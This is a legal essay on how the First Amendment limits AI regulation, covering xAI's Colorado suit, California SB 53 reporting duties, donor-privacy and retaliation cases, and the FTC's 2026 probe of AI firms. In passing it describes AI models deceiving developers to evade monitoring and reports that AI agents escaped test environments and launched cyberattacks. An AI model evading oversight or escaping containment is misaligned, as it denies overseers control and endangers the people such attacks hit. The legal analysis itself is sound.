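Colorado's best answer comes from *FAIR*. Refusing someone a mortgage because of her race is conduct, not speech, even when a bank uses software to make the decision. A score that ranks loan applicants is also very different from an editorial. xAI replies that the law imposed a duty on the developer as well as the bank, and that changing a general-purpose model to comply could affect Grok's answers to everyone. That argument has some force for a chatbot like Grok, but very little for a system built only to score loans. If xAI claims Grok's words as its own, it may also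 find it harder to avoid responsibility when Grok defames somebody.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, and the court allowed it. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). The department mainly argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause. It objected to the law's exemption for diversity efforts, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and claimed that the law would force companies to consider race and sex. The court could strike down the law on that ground without deciding whether designing a model is speech.

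Three days later, a magistrate judge froze enforcement. xAI and Colorado had agreed to the freeze, and the judge did not rule on the constitutional claims, though some accounts describe this as a court blocking the law. Under the terms set out in Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, xAI would wait to seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado had adopted final rules under the law or any replacement, and would then have 28 days to file. The Attorney General would not enforce SB 24-205, or investigate violations of it, until 14 days after the court ruled on that motion.

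The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the required risk-management programmes. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision that went against them.

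The lawsuit was still open in early October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the Attorney General would hold a hearing on the new rules on 26 October and that enforcement was still suspended. But xAI's most ambitious claim, that Colorado would make it redesign Grok, rested on a duty that no longer exists. If the company now challenges the notices, the case will depend largely on the tests for compelled disclosure, and a notice that software helped to reject a loan application is among the most factual kinds of disclosure.

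Another xAI lawsuit could raise the question of design again. In July 2026, the company challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, arguing that the ban restricts speech based on its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge declined on 4 September to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and the company appealed the same day.

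## Whether internal deliberations are shielded from regulators

Officials cannot easily enforce a duty to follow a safety framework unless they can find out what happened inside the company. The most revealing evidence may be in documents meant only for internal use, such as an engineer's warning or the memo the board relied on to approve a release. If a government demands these documents, even with a promise of confidentiality, the developer might argue that the First Amendment protects private debate. Courts have accepted versions of that argument from advocacy groups and political campaigns, but it rarely fits a company debating the safety of its own product.

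### What developers must file with the state

SB 53 requires some filings even when nobody suspects a violation. These include incident reports, covered in a section that the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. Large developers must also submit summaries on models they use internally, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

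| Filing | Who files it | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovering the incident | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Urgent notice to the police or another suitable authority | Every frontier developer | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident |
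| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | A summary of any such assessment |

Three kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, so someone at the company has to judge whether it shows such an increase.

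An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal use. According to the committee's analysis, the switch to confidential summaries was one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. Both the summaries and the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. However, the office or the Attorney General may share the incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. The clause allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

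None of these filings has to include the emails, drafts or minutes behind a report. California's Attorney General could still subpoena them while investigating whether a developer had misled the state or ignored its own framework.

### Whether a confidential filing is compelled speech

A confidential filing is compelled speech in the sense that the government makes a company state something. But judges have seldom treated routine reporting as a First Amendment problem, and companies have more often objected to it on other grounds. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC require salt producers to report how they were complying with an order about their prices. It held that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law, even out of "official curiosity", if the agency has the authority to ask and the demand is reasonably definite and relevant. The producers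 had argued mainly about the agency's powers and unreasonable searches, so the Court did not decide what the First Amendment requires. Still, the case helps explain why a regulator can often obtain a document in private that a legislature could not make the company publish merely because consumers were curious.

In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to a federal law that requires businesses to report large cash payments. A Missouri lawyer had left two clients' details off the tax form and argued that requiring them was compelled speech. The court saw little resemblance between giving facts to the tax authorities and displaying a political slogan. Attorney-client privilege, however, allowed him to withhold one client's details.

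The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), after an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings. The court pointed out that the SEC was the only audience, unlike in most compelled-speech cases. It did not rule on whether the SEC could later publish the holdings, because the SEC had not yet decided to do so.

Agencies still demand reports of this kind. On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The companies have 45 days to answer. The orders' definition of "document" includes employees' text messages and their exchanges with chatbots such as Claude. If the FTC used the same definition in an inquiry into AI safety, the agency could demand an engineer's conversation with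 a chatbot about whether a model was ready for release.

The Ninth Circuit is less permissive than the D.C. Circuit about requiring confidential reports. In *NetChoice* (2024), it applied the First Amendment to confidential assessments of online risks to children because the state was making companies judge lawful speech. Companies in California can therefore challenge a required filing even if it is confidential. But a report on stolen model weights is much more like the tax form in *Sindel* than like an opinion about harmful content.

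The internal-use summaries are harder to classify because they may contain forecasts. A developer could cite *Sanchez* and object to having to predict whether its model might escape its control. California would answer that SB 53 requires only a summary of any assessment the developer has made, and that the summary goes to a small group of officials who can't otherwise learn about unreleased models. California would probably win, even if a court applied a stricter test than the D.C. Circuit did in *Full Value*.

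### Members and donors

The best-established protection against confidential demands covers a group's members and donors. In 1956, Alabama tried to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation, and demanded the names and addresses of its members there. The NAACP turned over most of the other records the state wanted but withheld the membership list, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the organisation. People publicly known as members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so the Court expected disclosure to drive members away and discourage others from joining.

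*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended the protection to a routine filing that California promised to keep secret. The state made charities send the Attorney General the names and addresses of their largest donors every year. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. A plurality applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to an important state interest and narrowly tailored to it. California had an important interest in catching fraud, but it collected the filings from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) calls the requirement "blanket disclosure".

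The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 29 April 2026, when it held unanimously that First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that counsels women against abortion, could challenge a subpoena from New Jersey's Attorney General in federal court. The subpoena demanded donor records because the state wanted to contact a sample of donors and find out whether they had wrongly believed that the group provided abortions (Religion Clause, *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records*, 2026). Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that the subpoena caused an injury as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors.

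In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on when First Choice could sue. It did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, and it sent the case back to the Third Circuit.

A developer might cite Justice Gorsuch's opinion, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap*, which said the subpoena restricted how First Choice "may interact privately with its donors". The developer could argue that engineers likewise need privacy to speak frankly to one another. But donors choose to support a cause and can stop if supporting it becomes dangerous, whereas engineers at an AI company work together mainly because it employs them. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984) that commercial association gets only minimal protection. Religion Unplugged's *SCOTUS Unanimously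 Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers In NJ Case* reports that Gorsuch described the NAACP case as one about "affiliation with groups engaged in advocacy".

The 2021 ruling on charities' donor lists gives developers a somewhat better argument against SB 53's quarterly summaries, since California collects the summaries from every large developer before it suspects a problem. But there are only a few such companies. Unlike the donor lists, the summaries are also meant partly as a warning, which would be useless if the state had to wait for an accident before collecting them.

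Associational privacy fits some organisations around the developers much better than the developers themselves. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry into AI companies includes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the FTC asked METR to name its funders, METR could rely on *First Choice* fairly directly. It would have a weaker claim to withhold its test results, because they concern the models and not its supporters.

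### Political strategy

In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit extended First Amendment protection beyond names to a campaign's internal messages. Two couples had challenged Proposition 8, which California voters approved in 2008 to ban same-sex marriage. They asked the official campaign for its internal messages about strategy, hoping to learn what had motivated the measure. The court refused the request, reasoning that people who join together to advance a political belief need to work out their strategy and messages in private.

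Under *Perry*, the campaign first had to show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part or speaking freely. A sworn statement from one of its leaders was enough. The challengers then had to show that the internal messages were highly relevant, that their request was carefully tailored and that they could not get the information elsewhere. They failed, partly because the campaign had already agreed to hand over what it had told voters. The court limited the protection to messages among the core group who formulated the campaign's strategy and messaging.

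A developer's policy staff can also be a core group of this kind. If they privately discussed how to persuade voters to reject a ballot measure on AI audits, the company could probably invoke *Perry*, although a court might be less protective of paid staff than of a campaign's volunteers. Most safety debates are different because their purpose is to decide what to do with a product, even though an engineer who argues that a model is too dangerous to release may have strong political views.

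Board papers may mix test results with lobbying plans. Suppose a paper spends three pages on a model's performance in a cyberattack test and a fourth on how to lobby the legislature about such tests. A judge could order the company to produce the first three pages and let it black out the fourth. But the company might have to produce the fourth page too if it contained instructions for lobbyists to claim that the model had passed when it had failed. The state would have a good argument that the page was highly relevant to SB 53's ban on misleading statements and that the state couldn't get the information from anyone else.

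### Editorial decisions

A developer that regards its model as a form of expression might claim that its deliberations are as private as a newsroom's, but the Supreme Court refused to give even newsrooms that much protection in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979). Anthony Herbert, an army officer, had accused his superiors of covering up war crimes in Vietnam. He sued for defamation after the CBS programme *60 Minutes* cast doubt on his story. The programme's producer, Barry Lando, answered many questions but would not discuss what he had believed about his sources, his conversations with the presenter Mike Wallace, or why he had left material out.

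Herbert was a public figure, so he could win only if CBS had known its claims were false or had recklessly disregarded the truth. The Court thought it would be unfair to make him prove what the journalists had been thinking while forbidding him to ask them about it. But it did not order newsrooms to be opened generally, and in the same opinion it ruled out laws that expose editorial decisions merely to satisfy curiosity.

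SB 53's ban on false statements makes *Herbert* a particular problem for developers, because the good-faith exemption puts their beliefs at issue. A company that says it honestly believed its model was safe will find it hard to withhold what its testers told it if the Attorney General asks. Lando's conversations with Wallace mattered in *Herbert* because they were likewise evidence of what he believed.

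The editorial argument is stronger when the regulator doesn't suspect a violation. A demand for every internal discussion of how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, made just to see what the company thought, would be close to the kind of inquiry that the Court said would not survive. The developer would still have to persuade a court that training a model is an editorial activity, a question that remains unsettled after *Moody*.

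### Demands that look like punishment

All three grounds depend on what the documents contain or whom they identify. But the First Amendment can also block a demand for ordinary business records if an official makes it to punish a speaker.

In November 2023, Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported that X had placed big companies' ads next to antisemitic and white nationalist posts. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation days later under the state's consumer-protection and business laws, alleging that the group had manipulated data. Courthouse News reported that he demanded a wide range of records, including all internal documents and communications since the start of 2022. Media Matters sued, and a trial judge in Washington blocked the demand.

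In May 2025, the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction blocking the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters in *Media Matters v. Paxton*. MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters* quotes Judge Edwards, who wrote the opinion, as finding "uncontested evidence of Paxton's retaliatory motive". The court accepted that Texas had an interest in protecting consumers but held that this interest did not excuse unlawful means.

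The FTC then made its own demand for the group's records. According to an October 2025 order by the D.C. Circuit, the demand included every study the group had made or commissioned on social media advertising, the code needed to repeat each one, and the group's regular financial statements. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked this demand too. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* says that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and others had revealed a partisan motive in numerous public statements, and quotes the judge as finding "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The ACLU supported Media Matters, but the judge evidently agreed with the ACLU's main point.

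The D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend her order, citing the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported that the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026. In May, the FTC agreed not to issue a substantially similar one, according to Media Matters (2026).

These victories are unusual. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation notes that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena and almost never block one before the agency has asked a court to enforce it. Paxton did not contest the evidence about his motive, and the Commission's officials had spoken freely in public. A regulator who said less and demanded only what a real investigation needed would be much harder to stop. The protection also depends on the official's motive, so an official with no grudge might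 lawfully obtain some of the same records.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The same commission, still under Ferguson, is now investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened the inquiry during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

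On 14 October, the FTC sent each of the two companies a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By 4 November, the agency had taken no formal action against either company (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

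Neither company is likely to succeed in claiming that its safety debates are protected as private association. The FTC wants to know what the models did and whether the companies misled customers about them, and internal discussions are obvious evidence of both. A request for a company's plans to lobby against new AI laws would be easier to resist under *Perry*.

Anthropic has a more plausible argument about motive, because Judge Lin had already found that the government retaliated against it. The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic presented its plans for a stock market listing, and in its filing for that listing the company warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

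But the judge's finding concerned other officials, and the FTC has also demanded documents from OpenAI on the same subjects. The incidents are real, and the companies themselves disclosed several of them. According to Infobae, Ferguson's recent complaints are about what chatbots have done and who should be held responsible, whereas his statements about Media Matters concerned its speech. On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably lose a retaliation claim against the FTC. That could change if messages showed that an official had chosen the company because of Amodei's essays.

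Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that announced in October that all AI companies must give immediate notice of safety incidents. A task force can't bind companies by announcement alone, so the rule needs a statute or contract behind it. California could still designate the rule as a substitute for SB 53's own incident reports if it proved strict enough.

### Legal privilege and trade secrets

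A company that receives a demand like the FTC's will usually first invoke attorney-client privilege. The leading case is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the answers because the employees were giving the lawyers information they needed to advise the company. The tax authorities could still question the employees about the payments themselves. An AI developer could likewise withhold an engineer's account to its lawyers of how a model escaped a test, but the engineer could not refuse to tell the FTC what the model had done.

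Copying a lawyer into a safety debate is not enough to make it privileged. The Ninth Circuit asks whether getting legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication that had several (*In re Grand Jury*, 2021). A weekly meeting on whether a model is ready for release would usually fail that test, even if the company's general counsel attended. Reports by outside investigators can also be subject to disclosure. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One's lawyers hired a security firm to investigate. A court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

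In the Ninth Circuit, a company that shows a regulator a privileged memo to prove that it acted responsibly usually loses the privilege against everyone else, even if the regulator promised confidentiality (*In re Pacific Pictures*, 2012). The families of people harmed by the company's model could then ask for the same memo.

Trade-secret law rarely lets a company withhold a document from a regulator that has the power to demand it, but it limits what the regulator may do with it afterwards. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authorization, and the FTC generally has to keep material it obtains through investigative demands confidential, though not from Congress.

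Under California's SB 53, the annual public summary of incident reports may not compromise a developer's trade secrets, but officials who share an individual report only have to consider that risk. An Anthropic report about a model that evaded its controls could therefore reach the federal government, including the Department of War, which has already argued in court that the company might tamper with its models. Anthropic could ask the state to remove technical details first, but SB 53 would not let it block the transfer.
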